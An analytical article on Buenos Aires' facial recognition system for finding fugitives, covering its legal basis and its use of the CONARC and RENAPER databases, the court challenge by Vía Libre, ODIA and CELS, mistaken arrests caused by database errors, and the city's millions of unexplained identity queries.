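# Beatriz Busaniche and Fundación Vía Libre on facial recognition surveillance in Buenos Aires

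## How the system worked and who challenged it

The Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos (SRFP, or fugitive facial recognition system) is software that the city government of Buenos Aires connected to its street and subway cameras in April 2019. It compared the faces of passers-by with photographs of people wanted by Argentine courts and alerted the police when two faces looked alike. The city ran it continuously for eleven months. Several civil-society groups opposed it, including Fundación Vía Libre, the digital-rights foundation that Beatriz Busaniche leads. A lawsuit by another association has kept the system off since 2022, and it was still off when Amnesty International wrote *Estado de vigilancia* (2026).

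Diego Santilli, then deputy head of the city government, announced the plan in early April 2019. He argued that no person could remember thousands of wanted faces and promised that the city would use the technology only to find people the courts were looking for, according to El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes*. On 24 April, the city's Ministry of Justice and Security made that promise a rule in Resolution 398/2019.

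The lawyer Romina Costa describes the rules in the resolution's annex (Costa (2023), in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*). The police could use the SRFP for tasks that prosecutors or courts requested, and to detect people under a court order whose names appeared in the Consulta Nacional de Rebeldías y Capturas (CONARC), the national list of people wanted by the courts. Loading anyone else's image required a judge's order. Once the police had carried out an order, or the order had lapsed, the city had to destroy that person's data. The resolution also invited the city's Ombudsman to audit the system.

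This made the SRFP part of the camera network already regulated by Law 5688, the city's public-security law. That law allows surveillance only where it suits a specific situation, and with as little intrusion as possible, as the law firm Marval noted in *Facial Recognition in the City of Buenos Aires*. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), a civil-rights group, sent the city a list of questions the day after the announcement. In *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019), ADC objected that the wording did not define "tasks requested" by prosecutors and courts, and listed them as a purpose separate from the search for fugitives.

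### From the wanted list to the street

A national decree created CONARC in 2009 so that courts, prosecutors and police forces could share information, and the criminal-records office of the national Justice Ministry runs it. It covers more than fugitives. Besides arrest warrants and declarations that a defendant has failed to appear, it holds summonses and requests to establish someone's whereabouts. It listed about 35,000 people when the SRFP started. The federal prosecution service, the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), collected these details in an inquiry into the city's use of national identity data. It also obtained a 2021 report in which the head of the records office wrote that the office did not know how the SRFP worked and had signed no agreement with the city ministry.

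City officials told the court that they updated their copy of the list every day through an automatic connection. The system also needed a photograph of each person on the list, which the city got from the Registro Nacional de las Personas (RENAPER), the national registry that issues identity cards and stores the photograph of every resident who has one. The city sent an identity number, and RENAPER's computers returned the data on the current card and the stored photograph. Flavio Brocca, RENAPER's head of information technology, testified that the requests travelled through an encrypted tunnel and that the registry logged the document number, the time, the result and the machine that sent the request. The log did not show why the city wanted each photograph.

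A judge later had the Airport Security Police, a national force, examine the city's computers, and the findings fit this account. According to extracts that the Ministerio Público Fiscal reproduced, the examiners found a file listing people, exported from CONARC, which the city apparently used to query RENAPER. They also found that the search engine contained a table of 40,689 personal records with court cases, linked to a second table of faces.

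The city ran the software on 300 cameras at a time, rotating it among all its working cameras in subway stations and at street level. The software picked faces out of the live video and compared each one with the stored photographs. The city said it kept no image of people who produced no match, but the software has to measure a passer-by's face to establish that the person is not on the list.

When the software found a match, it produced an alert with the time, the camera, the face from the video, the photograph from the list and the details of the court case. The police monitoring centre treated the alert like an emergency call. ADC learned that officers in the street received it on their phones through a Telegram channel. Officers stopped the person and checked their identity. If it matched the record, they contacted the court responsible for the case for instructions. A man police stopped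 in June 2019 wrote that the officer had shown him an alert with the photograph from his own identity card.

### Templates, scores and thresholds

Facial recognition software converts each face into a template, a list of numbers describing its features, and compares templates rather than pictures because two pictures of the same person are never identical. A good program produces more similar templates for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The city told the court that its software used 562 points on the face.

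The software compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. This score measures how close the two lists of numbers are, not the probability that the two faces belong to one person. Somebody therefore has to set a threshold, the minimum score at which the software sends an alert.

Setting the threshold for a match means choosing between two kinds of mistake. A wanted man filmed from above, in poor light and wearing a cap, may score lower against his identity-card photograph than a stranger with similar features who looks straight into the lens. A high threshold makes the software miss the wanted man, and lowering it enough to catch him leads the police to stop the stranger as well. Sharper images or a better algorithm reduce both kinds of mistake, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

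The length of the list matters too, because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the match threshold allows one false match per million comparisons. With 35,000 photographs on the list, each innocent passer-by would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of setting off an alert, and a crowd of 100,000 would produce roughly 3,500 false alerts. A stricter threshold of one false match per 100 million comparisons would cut this to about 35, but the system would miss more fugitives.

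No such calculation is possible for the real SRFP because the city never disclosed its threshold. When ADC asked, the city replied only that alerts required a high percentage of biometric match. It had tested the software on its own staff, with different cameras, angles and lighting and with glasses, hoods and beards, but it did not answer ADC's explicit questions about error rates. In court, the city maintained that there was no threshold of error at all, because the software analysed biometric data and not mere resemblance. This is hard to accept because, in Costa's summary of the same reply, the city described alerts that depended on the similarity settings in force, which are a form of threshold.

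### Who supplied the software

The city bought the SRFP from Danaide S.A. without a competitive tender. It published the general contract terms at seven in the evening on 3 April 2019 and approved the technical specifications two minutes later. On 22 April it awarded the contract, for 1,511,300 US dollars, and the system went live two days later. The legal ground for skipping a tender was that the new service had to be compatible with the existing "digital ring" of video monitoring and vehicle control, which Danaide had won the contract for in 2016 as the only bidder. Costa finds this plausible but insufficient, since nobody could know in 2019 whether another company would have made an offer. The specifications required capacity for up to 100,000 wanted faces, nearly three times the number of people then in CONARC.

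A Danaide developer testified in June 2022 that the company had written practically all of its product, UltraIP, except the engine that recognises faces. When the judge asked where the engine came from, the developer cited a confidentiality agreement and did not answer. The trade publication Biometric Update later wrote that the Russian company NtechLab had "reportedly" supplied it (Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*), but neither the city's answers to ADC nor the developer's testimony confirms this. The city also refused to explain the algorithm in detail or release the source code. Without the engine's name and version, outsiders cannot look up how it performs in independent tests, or whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

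### SIBIOS and the door to RENAPER

The photographs already existed because Argentina has long collected biometric data on its whole population. Everyone who applies for an identity card or passport gives RENAPER fingerprints, a photograph and a signature. In 2011 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner gave the police access to this data through Decree 1766/2011, which created the Sistema Federal de Identificación Biométrica para la Seguridad (SIBIOS). In *Seguridad y biometría en cuestión* (2020), the sociologist Alina Rios treats SIBIOS as a case of building a large biometric database of the general population.

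*Your software is my biology*, written by the Argentine group Nodo TAU for GISWatch in 2014, describes how SIBIOS works. RENAPER supplies it with fingerprints and faces. The fingerprints go into an automated matching system that began with eight million records, and the Federal Police use the faces to answer identification requests. The Federal Police, the Gendarmerie, the Coast Guard, the Airport Security Police, the immigration directorate and RENAPER have access, and provinces can join by agreement. The city of Buenos Aires joined in January 2012.

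Accounts differ on how the SRFP obtained its photographs. Amnesty International describes the source as RENAPER's SIBIOS database, but the Ministerio Público Fiscal traces the photographs to a separate agreement that the city ministry and RENAPER signed in February 2019, about two months before the public heard of the plan. Under that agreement, the city would submit a list of names and identity numbers, and RENAPER would provide the photographs for processing in a system referred to in the agreement as FACE-ID. Only authorised staff could use the photographs. The city could not pass them on, and when it no longer needed them it had to destroy them and draw up a record in the presence of a RENAPER representative.

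The agreement relied on an exception in Argentina's data-protection law that lets security forces process personal data without consent, as far as their legal duties strictly require. Its purposes were wider than those of Resolution 398/2019, covering the prevention and investigation of crimes in general as well as work for courts and prosecutors. The resolution limited the SRFP to people on the wanted list, but the agreement, which was two months older, allowed the city to request photographs for ordinary police work. RENAPER's log did not record the purpose of each request, so it could not be used to distinguish requests for the SRFP from those for ordinary police work.

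### Switched off, then written into law

The city stopped using the system because of the pandemic, before any judge ordered it to. The examiners' analysis of the system's records shows continuous use until 22 March 2020 and sporadic use until 12 December. City officials, however, said they had switched it off in April 2020, when masks became compulsory. The city formally suspended the system in July, retroactive to April, and lifted the suspension in December.

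On 22 October 2020, the city legislature passed Law 6339, which added the SRFP to Law 5688. Until then, the system's legal basis had been a ministerial resolution. The new law defined the system's purpose as identifying fugitives through real-time video analysis. It repeated the ban on loading data on people who are not in CONARC, this time explicitly mentioning biometric data, and removed prosecutors from the list of those who could request tasks. It also created a special commission of five legislators to monitor the city's video-surveillance systems.

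Costa notes that Law 6588 of November 2022 declared both Law 6339 and Resolution 398/2019 no longer in force. But Law 6588 also consolidated the city's statutes, and prosecutors were still citing the limit on the SRFP as an article of Law 5688 in April 2023. The amendments most likely remain in force as part of Law 5688.

### Busaniche, Vía Libre and the other organisations

Vía Libre began as a free-software organisation, and its work on who controls the code that people depend on led it to copyright, electronic voting and then surveillance. Its president, Busaniche, teaches at the University of Buenos Aires and has written on all of these subjects. According to GISWatch, the foundation warned about the privacy risks of SIBIOS, a state biometric system, years before the city bought any facial recognition software. It did so with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights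 group.

Vía Libre's formal role in the lawsuit over the SRFP was limited. Biometric Update credits Vía Libre and two other organisations with winning the challenge, but the judgment of the city's administrative court No. 4 in *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino* (2022) lists it as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider that gives the court an opinion without becoming a party.

In 2020, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA) brought a collective amparo, a fast court action to protect constitutional rights. Derechos Digitales' *Amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908/2020-0* explains that ODIA is a registered association entitled to sue on behalf of a group. The Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human-rights organisation known for its work on the crimes of the last dictatorship and on police violence, joined the case as a party in 2021. ADC had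 already devoted a chapter to SIBIOS in *The identity we can't change* (2017). It does not appear among the parties or the amici in that judgment, but its information requests brought much of the system's design to light.

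## The arguments of Vía Libre and of the city government

### The 2012 campaign against SIBIOS

In January 2012, a few weeks after the decree that created SIBIOS, Vía Libre and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published a joint text objecting to the new system's reach. Police fingerprint files had until recently covered only suspects and convicts. SIBIOS would give the Federal Police about 14 million digitised fingerprints, many of them from ordinary people applying for identity documents. The government had begun registering newborn babies and expected the system to hold more than 40 million fingerprints within two years.

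In the text, the two organisations also anticipated something close to the SRFP. President Fernández de Kirchner had welcomed the prospect of matching unknown faces from surveillance cameras with the photographs in SIBIOS, and Buenos Aires already had more than 1,000 street cameras. The organisations warned that such matching could lead to mass political surveillance.

Busaniche's own contribution, which The Standard CIO ran in Spanish, was about protest. Argentina's social and political movements have long taken their demands to the streets. She argued that it is important for activists to be able to "remain anonymous in their demonstrations", especially when they oppose the government. A system that can identify any face in a crowd removes that protection. She concluded that SIBIOS threatened civil and political rights as well as privacy.

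The joint text added a historical argument. A law from a military dictatorship had made identity documents compulsory, and the two organisations asked whether the people behind the decree had considered what the last dictatorship would have done with such a database. This argument does not depend on any official having misused SIBIOS, because it concerns what a later government might do. That makes it hard to refute, but it also applies to other records, such as tax files, that would be useful to a dictatorship. A database of faces differs from tax files because the police can use it from a distance on people who have shown nobody a document, including most demonstrators.

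The national government defended SIBIOS as "a major qualitative leap in security, in the fight against crime". The director of RENAPER, Mora Arqueta, told an interviewer that the aim was to hold as much information about people as possible. The campaigners took this as an admission that a scheme for numbering citizens had become one for collecting data on them. Vía Libre and EFF asked Argentines to judge the database by the power it would give to whoever held it, rather than by its present purpose, as the government wanted.

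### Anonymity in the street

Two of the main arguments against the SRFP come directly from that campaign: people keep some privacy in public places, and the police should not reuse data that the state collected for identity cards. In the lawsuit, ODIA, CELS and two residents, Paula Castillejo Arias and Víctor Leopoldo Castillejo Rivero, added that the system scans everyone to find a few people and that it makes too many mistakes. Vía Libre's own arguments as an amicus are harder to identify, because the judge of administrative court No. 4 listed the amici, who also included Access Now and the state workers' union ATE, and then summarised the arguments of the parties.

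Vía Libre and EFF distinguished being seen from being identified, in answer to the objection that people in the street are already visible. Passers-by can see a person, but almost none of them know the person's name. Facial recognition linked to a national registry supplies the name and, with enough cameras, a record of where the person went. People can reasonably expect the state not to do this routinely, so the state can intrude on their privacy even if it films only public streets.

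In its answer to the lawsuit, the city called the alleged dangers to privacy and free movement dogmatic and unfounded. But in the same document it cited an agreement with the city's Ombudsman to protect people's privacy, including their "expectation of privacy" in the street. The city therefore accepted that such an expectation exists, but argued that the SRFP leaves it intact because the software picks out only people whom a court is looking for.

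### Scanning everyone to find a few

CELS disputed that position. To find one wanted person, the software has to analyse the face of everyone who walks past the camera. People cannot avoid this, and they do not know about it because no signs mark the cameras. CELS concluded that the method was disproportionate to its aim. The two residents made the related argument that the city was taking sensitive data from every passer-by without consent.

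The city responded in court that the SRFP cannot identify everyone who passes a camera. It said the system can only compare them with the people on the search list, and keeps no image of anyone else. This is the strongest part of the city's case. If the system works as described, no official sees the comparison of an innocent person's face, and no record of it remains. An ordinary identity check is more intrusive, because an officer stops the person and reads their name.

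But the protection depends on the list, which officials can change. The same cameras and software would find journalists or trade unionists just as readily if somebody loaded their photographs, and a person walking through a station cannot check who is on the list that day. The city's reply therefore does not resolve Busaniche's worry about demonstrators, at least until someone outside the police can verify what the system is searching for. The worry has not faded. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) covers the SRFP together with government policies to curb protest and the chilling effect of surveillance, in which people hold back from lawful activity when they think the state is watching.

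ODIA also alleged that the software used every face it scanned, not just those in CONARC, to improve its own performance. If so, passers-by would be supplying a private company with training material. The city's statement that it kept no unmatched images suggests otherwise, but does not establish what the supplier's engine did with them. As a condition of the system's return, a court ruling now forbids the supplier to train its own artificial intelligence on footage from the city's cameras, according to *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026).

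### Mistakes, and whose they are

The residents who joined the lawsuit argued that an alert reverses the presumption of innocence. The police stop someone because the system has flagged them, and that person then has to explain to the state why they have nothing to do with the case. The residents also disputed the alerts' accuracy, and accused the city of misleading the public by claiming that the system was 92, 96 or even 100 per cent effective.

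ODIA tried to calculate the real rate from the city's own figures. The system had produced 3,059 alerts by 15 August 2019, and the police had brought 1,648 people before the courts by 30 October. ODIA divided the second figure by the first and got 53.87 per cent, though elsewhere in the same complaint it put effectiveness below 50 per cent. The result is not a valid measure of accuracy, because the two counts end eleven weeks apart and an alert that leads to no court appearance is not necessarily a mistake. A correctly recognised person may have left the station before an officer arrived. Still, many alerts ended without anybody going before a judge, which is at least a reason to ask the city for proper numbers.

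The city replied that the failures ODIA described came from errors in CONARC, a national database that the city does not run. It said the software had produced no false positives since its last adjustments in September 2019. In effect, the city was claiming that the software no longer mistook one face for another and that the only remaining errors were in the database's records. This also implies that the software had mistaken faces before then.

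CELS accepted that keeping CONARC up to date was not the city's job, but argued that an authority that sends police after people based on a faulty list must create a way to catch the errors. This seems right. In November 2019 the head of the national records office had formally noted that some warrants lacked the wanted person's identity number. A clerk might hesitate over such an entry, but an automatic system passes it on. It made no difference to Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police arrested at a train station in 2019 over a robbery in a distant place he had never visited, which office had made the mistake. His case opens The Japan Times's (2024) copy of a Thomson Reuters Foundation article on the system.

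The argument from error weakens as the technology improves, a limitation its supporters seldom mention. In 2012, Vía Libre and EFF expected matching software to get better, and this was part of what alarmed them, because they considered perfect tracking incompatible with a free society. A system that never confused two faces would resolve most of ODIA's complaint about accuracy but make Busaniche's complaint about anonymity more serious.

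### The arrests

When Diego Santilli announced the SRFP, El Cronista reported, he said that the city already had the cameras and monitoring centres and that the new software would let the city use them to help fight crime. His point about the limits of human memory explains why the city wanted software for this. Even diligent officers watching screens will miss nearly all the fugitives who pass, and a fugitive who is never recognised may never stand trial. The victims of these crimes also have rights. In court the city added that broad sections of the public were demanding that their representatives protect them better, and that the plaintiffs did not speak for those people.

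By the city's figures, the results were considerable. If the police brought 1,648 people before the courts between late April and the end of October 2019, they averaged almost nine a day, and the total was equal to nearly 5 per cent of a national list of about 35,000 people.

Officials sometimes claimed more than this. In April 2022 Emmanuel Ferrario, then deputy head of the city government, wrote on Twitter that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. He was answering Javier Milei, then a national deputy, who had shared extracts from the ruling that suspended the system (El Cronista, *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*). Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that the authorities credited the system with detecting over 1,700 fugitives by the time it was suspended. Ferrario's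 number is difficult to reconcile with that total, which covered fugitives of every kind, including people accused of homicide, robbery and sexual crimes. CONARC also lists people not accused of serious crimes, and those who were accused had not necessarily been convicted.

Some of the people the system found were wanted for serious offences, and arresting them was a substantial benefit. But the totals don't show how many of the 1,700 were dangerous, or how many the police would have found anyway. The city would need both figures to show what the SRFP added to public safety.

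### Identity-card photographs as police data

The reuse argument starts from the data protection principle that an authority that collects personal data for one purpose should not use it for another without good reason. Argentines could not refuse to give RENAPER their photographs, because the law obliges them to have an identity card, and nobody asked them whether the police could search the pictures. Vía Libre and EFF argued in 2012 that police use of this material departed from the registry's original purpose. According to the Ministerio Público Fiscal, the city joined SIBIOS on 12 January 2012, one day after the Spanish version of the campaign text.

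The city's legal answer was the exception for security forces in the data-protection law, on which its agreement with RENAPER relied. Its technical answer was that RENAPER sent no "biometric data" about anybody, only the photograph attached to an identity number, which the city then processed to find people wanted by the courts. But a photograph becomes biometric data when software turns it into a template, so the city was in effect conceding that it did the conversion itself.

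There was also a dispute about whose data the city had requested. After the first court order against the system, Marcelo D'Alessandro, the city's security minister, denied any irregularity. He said the SRFP identified only wanted people and the city had made its other RENAPER queries for other purposes, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* (2022). That may well be true of many queries, because the agreement with RENAPER did cover ordinary investigations. But it is an awkward defence against the reuse argument, because it confirms that a channel the public knew mainly as a way of finding fugitives was used for broader police work.

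Vía Libre and EFF had also argued for keeping such data to a minimum because large biometric databases were "a honeypot of sensitive data", attractive to criminals and identity thieves. In October 2021 an anonymous Twitter account published identity-card images and details of several dozen Argentines, including politicians and footballers, and someone who claimed to have a copy of the whole registry offered to sell data from it. The Interior Ministry, which was responsible for RENAPER, denied that anyone had broken into the database. It said somebody had misused valid Health Ministry credentials to look people up, and it filed a criminal complaint.

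Even if the government's account is correct, the episode supports part of the 2012 warning. The weak point was one of the many public bodies allowed to consult the registry, and every new agreement adds another such body. This supports the campaign's demand to restrict sharing more than the picture of hackers breaking into a central database. The SRFP's connection had a similar weakness. Tomás Pomar, ODIA's president, told Abel that the city had requested very large amounts of data from RENAPER and that nobody had monitored the traffic.

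### Putting the arguments through the proportionality test

Since neither privacy nor public safety is absolute, lawyers use a proportionality test to decide when the state may limit a right. Pérez Trench applies this test to facial recognition in *Los sistemas de reconocimiento facial*. Under the test, a limit must have a proper legal basis and a legitimate aim, it must be suited to that aim, no milder measure may work as well, and the benefit must justify the harm to the right. A measure must meet every requirement, so a large benefit cannot make up for a missing legal basis.

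Nobody in the case disputed that finding fugitives is a legitimate aim. The reuse argument bears on legality, because a law that permits one use of data does not automatically permit another. The city could cite Resolution 398/2019, its agreement with RENAPER, and Law 6339, which elected legislators had passed. On this basis, it argued that judges should not intrude on decisions belonging to other branches of government.

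The complaints about error bear on the system's suitability, but they are weaker on this point than they seem. A measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim at all. A system that finds hundreds of wanted people does contribute, even if it also stops the wrong people, so the arrests are enough for the city to meet this test.

Santilli's remark about memory is an argument that the software is necessary because no group of officers could do the same work by eye. That rules out relying on officers to recognize faces, but not other alternatives, such as sending officers to the addresses of the most dangerous fugitives, or running the software only in certain places and only for serious crimes. ODIA argued that other governments had settled such questions through an impact assessment before starting, and that Buenos Aires had not done one.

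**Balance.** The remaining question is whether the arrests justify scanning everyone, the loss of anonymity at demonstrations and the burden of mistaken stops. A few errors might be acceptable for catching killers, but it is much less clear that they would be acceptable for finding people who are required to give a court their address. An impact assessment is meant to compare such harms and benefits. Without one, the Juzgado de 1ª Instancia de Buenos Aires (2022), the court that first suspended the system, considered that it could not weigh the limit on privacy against the benefits for security.

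The city's case would look considerably better if the list contained only CONARC's arrest warrants for violent crimes. Each match would bring more benefit, and there would be fewer false alerts. The objection about anonymity would remain, since the cameras would still analyse everyone.

### Is privacy the right complaint?

Some critics of SIBIOS think that criticizing biometrics on privacy grounds alone concedes too much. Torrano and Barrionuevo (2016) make this objection in *Políticas extractivistas sobre el cuerpo*, which recounts how states first used biometrics to register immigrants and criminals, then extended it to entire populations in this century. The title describes SIBIOS as an extractive policy on the body, in which the state takes information from people's bodies much as a mining company takes ore from land.

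The objection matters because a government can meet many privacy complaints by managing the data better, for example by encrypting the photographs, logging each request and deleting what it no longer needs. The state would still be treating every resident as it once treated suspects, and a proportionality test centred on the individual's privacy might not count this as a loss. The objection applies less to Busaniche's 2012 argument than it may seem, since she presented anonymity as a condition of political action, and the joint text urged Argentines to debate the power that such a database confers. It applies more to much of the later litigation, which concentrated on personal data and missing studies.

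### A ban or conditions

Vía Libre is hostile to these systems, but its recorded demands are for limits rather than a ban. In the English text of 2012, it called nationwide collection of biometric data "irrationally excessive" but ended by asking the government to limit unnecessary collection, retention and sharing. In the Spanish version, it asked that these be kept to the strict minimum needed for specific objectives. Meeting that demand would have meant a much smaller SIBIOS, or perhaps none.

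According to Biometric Update, the foundation took part in a hearing in February 2024 that it described as setting the conditions for the SRFP's return. The city's security ministry proposed switching the system on and auditing it while it ran. Busaniche said this could not happen because the court had prohibited the system's use until the legally required controls were in place. "The big problem is who does the audit and how," she said. The court told the city, ODIA, CELS and Vía Libre to agree on a framework, a budget and a method.

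In these remarks, Vía Libre supports a suspension with conditions for ending it. They do not show that the foundation would welcome the system once an auditor had approved it, because Busaniche was explaining what the ruling required, and someone who wanted a permanent ban could have said the same. The foundation's position also did not clearly change between 2012 and 2024, since the earlier demand concerned a national database and the later one a city's use of cameras. CELS stated its own view more explicitly, calling on the state to comply "at the very least" with the conditions for searching for fugitives and to open a broad discussion of the system's effects (CELS, in *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023)).

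The difference between a ban and conditions now matters in practice. Abel reported in October 2026 that the courts had lifted the suspension on condition that the system can be audited, and that the city intended to have judges request each profile instead of loading CONARC automatically. This change would largely address the complaints about faulty records and about officials adding names of their own, but it would do little for a demonstrator who does not want the police to be able to recognise her.

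## Mistaken stops and searches for people not on the fugitive list

### Guillermo Ibarrola's six days

Guillermo Ibarrola, a single father who packed chicken in a food plant, was walking through Retiro station in 2019 when police arrested him for an armed robbery in Bahía Blanca, 600 kilometres away. They held him for six days in a small cell, where he slept on bare concrete, and told him he could face up to 15 years in prison. They then took him to Bahía Blanca. Just before he was due to be jailed there, a prosecutor noticed that the robber was a different, slightly older Guillermo Ibarrola. The arrested man was released with his shoelaces, a coffee and a bus ticket home. This account comes from the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023), a reprint of a Wired investigation. A shorter version in the AI Incident Database gives the detention as five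 days.

Somebody had entered Ibarrola's identity number in the other man's record, so RENAPER supplied Ibarrola's photograph and the cameras identified him. He said the facial recognition system had worked correctly and the database was wrong.

An identity check in the street doesn't catch a record error like this one. When the software confuses two faces, the officer can see from the person's identity card that they are not the wanted person. But Ibarrola's name, ID number and face all matched the alert, so the check seemed to confirm that he was the robber, and only someone who knew the robbery case could see the mistake.

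Judge Elena Liberatori of administrative court No. 4 summarised similar cases, collected by the city's Ombudsman, in her 2022 judgment. On 7 May 2019 police stopped a man at Retiro over a warrant for someone with a different surname. The Ombudsman's office wrote to the police and the records office to have the entry corrected, but it was still there in November. On 31 May police held a woman for an hour at Constitución station, although a court had dismissed the case behind the alert five weeks earlier. In June another man lost more than three hours over a robbery case from 2002, and officers took his fingerprints and photograph before letting him go. Police detained another person twice because of the same faulty record.

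### 141 people out of 1,648

The usual figure for mistaken detentions comes from the lawsuit, in which ODIA and CELS argued that 141 of 1,648 people detained (8.6 per cent) were false positives. Canal Abierto, an Argentine news site, defines false positives as people for whom there was no arrest request. The 1,648 is the city's count of people brought before the courts by 30 October 2019. Canal Abierto gives no separate period for the 141.

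Wired, citing city officials, reported "at least 140 other database errors" besides Ibarrola's. His case brings the total to 141, so this is very probably the same count. But Wired described it as covering police checks as well as arrests, over the whole period until the shutdown in March 2020. If that is right, some of the 141 may not belong among the 1,648, and the true share would be somewhat lower.

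The total is uncertain too. Marcelo D'Alessandro, then the security minister, said in November 2021 that it was more than 2,000, and later told Wired's reporters that it was almost 1,700. The 141 mistakes would be 7 or 8 per cent of those totals, so the rough size of the problem is clear even though the exact percentage is uncertain.

In February 2022 the security ministry told the court that police had detained nobody because of a false positive. This is compatible with the plaintiffs' figure because the ministry counted only matching errors as false positives. The ministry also said that when an officer finds that the software has confused two people, the officer reports the error and lets the person go. It regarded that person as delayed rather than detained. Its answer therefore left out the people most likely to be affected by matching errors, and the city has not published how many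 there were.

### Errors per stop and errors per face

The lawsuit's figure of 8.6 per cent is a share of the people police detained, who were a tiny fraction of those who walked past the cameras. If the software had misjudged 8.6 per cent of all the faces it scanned, it could have produced about 120,000 false alerts a day in the subway alone, which carries over 1.4 million passengers daily.

The share of alerts that are wrong can be much higher than the share of innocent people who are wrongly flagged. In a hypothetical case, a million people pass the cameras, 100 of them are wanted, and the software detects 90 of those. It also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 innocent people when it checks each person against the whole list, which adds about 10 false alerts. About one alert in ten is then wrong, even though the software was right about 99.999 per cent of the innocent people. If it wrongly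 flags one in 10,000 instead, there are about 100 false alerts, more than the 90 correct ones.

The share also depends on how many of the people passing the cameras are wanted. With only 10 wanted people in the million, the better of these two systems would produce 9 correct alerts and the same 10 false ones. Moving the cameras to a place with fewer fugitives would make the results look worse even if the system stayed the same.

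Real systems have done much worse than either example. Human Rights Watch's *Facial recognition system and children's rights* (2020), a letter to the city's mayor, cites a police trial at a Berlin train station in 2017 and 2018 with an average false-positive rate of 0.34 per cent, which the German authorities considered unacceptable. In the hypothetical crowd, that rate would produce about 3,400 false alerts. The letter notes that Buenos Aires officials had spoken publicly of error rates of 3 per cent or more. Such a rate would be alarming as a share of all faces scanned but quite good as a share of alerts, so the figure is of little use unless the officials say which they mean.

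This arithmetic does not cover Ibarrola's case, which was a record error. The number of such errors depends on how many faulty entries the list contains, and even software that never confused two faces would flag every innocent person whose ID number was on it. If the city is right that the 141 cases came from errors in CONARC, they are almost no evidence of the software's accuracy, though they do show how the police treated people because of the list.

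### The faults in CONARC

In October 2020 the national records office suspended CONARC's general service to clean up the data, and the list shrank from about 46,000 records to 33,000. The city had stopped using the SRFP continuously seven months earlier, so the cameras had been searching from the uncleaned list. Some of the deleted records probably belonged to closed cases rather than naming the wrong person, but an out-of-date order can also get somebody detained, as happened to the woman at Constitución.

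Marval's *News in the Facial Recognition System* attributes many of the faults to judges and court staff who did not send the records office the details that Law 22,117 requires, such as the wanted person's full name, date of birth and identity number.

In November 2021, after the clean-up, the head of the records office warned the court that using CONARC for the SRFP could still lead to wrongful arrests. He wrote that his office checked the list constantly but could not rule out errors, because suspects give false names, court staff make mistakes when entering details, and courts are sometimes late in reporting that they have withdrawn an order. His warning is strong evidence because he was describing the weaknesses of his own database. It also weakens the city's defence that it had fixed the system in September 2019, since adjusting the software could not correct the courts' records.

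CONARC also listed children. Human Rights Watch examined 28 archived versions of the list, which the Justice Ministry published online at the time, and found at least 166 children in it between May 2017 and May 2020. Theft was the most common accusation, with 63 cases. In October 2019, the city's security ministry had told ODIA that the SRFP did not identify children, incorrectly claiming that "CONARC does not contain the data of minors".

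Children also run a higher risk of matching errors. Their faces change quickly, and Argentine law requires a new identity-card photograph only between the ages of five and eight and again at 14, so a 13-year-old's picture may be more than five years old. The staff the city tested the software on were all adults. Human Rights Watch calculated from US government laboratory tests that three algorithms from NtechLab, the reported supplier of the SRFP's engine, falsely matched children aged 10 to 16 six times as often as adults aged 24 to 40.

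This calculation applies to Buenos Aires only if that report is right. It probably is, because NtechLab's website listed the contractor's product, UltraIP, among the company's partners. The letter does not describe any case in which police stopped a child because of an alert.

### Ten million queries

Such mistakes can happen even when a system is used only for its intended purpose. The first evidence that the city went beyond that purpose came from comparing two lists. Roberto Andrés Gallardo, the first judge in the case, asked the Justice Ministry who was in CONARC and asked RENAPER whose data the city had requested. CONARC listed about 40,000 people when the ministry replied, while RENAPER's files showed 9.9 million requests from the city's security ministry between April 2019 and March 2022.

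Repeated requests for the same fugitives cannot explain the difference. The Airport Security Police, who examined the files for the court, found 7,087,359 different identity numbers, roughly one for every six Argentines, in the part covering the period up to December 2021.

The Ministerio Público Fiscal later obtained monthly totals from RENAPER that add up to more than 18 million queries between February 2019 and August 2022. Its yearly figures for 2019 to 2021 come to almost 15 million, far more than the total drawn from the court's files for nearly the same period. This may be because the court's files listed people, with the number of queries beside each name, so counting lines would understate the number of queries. Both totals are hundreds of times the number of names on the wanted list.

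Judging by their timing, most of the queries were probably not for live facial recognition. The ministry made more than 750,000 in March 2020, three times the monthly average of the year before, as the lockdown emptied the streets. Queries peaked at over 1.1 million in April 2021, when the SRFP was off. Flavio Brocca of RENAPER also testified that loading so many people into the system would have made it unusable. This evidence weakens the suspicion that the cameras were used to look for millions of Argentines, but it does not explain why the ministry wanted their data.

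Gallardo picked out well-known names from the files. The city had queried Vice-President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner 226 times, President Alberto Fernández 76 times and Javier Milei, then a national deputy, 32 times. The names also included Estela de Carlotto and Hebe de Bonafini, who led organisations of relatives of the dictatorship's victims, as well as union leaders, business owners, journalists and a Supreme Court judge. Patricia Bullrich, who as national security minister had helped inaugurate the system at Retiro, appeared 18 times. Prosecutors then compared the files with their own staff list and found 84 colleagues.

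D'Alessandro said these were ordinary identity checks. He told Wired that the city checked people entering football grounds and festivals through a programme called Tribuna Segura, and that courts often asked it to confirm the vice-president's identity because she faced many criminal cases. Some queries have an obvious innocent explanation, such as the 92 on Arshak Karhanyan, a city police officer who had disappeared. Stadium checks might also account for many of the ordinary people, though they fit badly with a peak in the middle of the pandemic. If courts made 226 requests about the vice-president, there should have been a good deal of paperwork. Gallardo said the government never managed to explain why it had requested so much data on people who were not fugitives.

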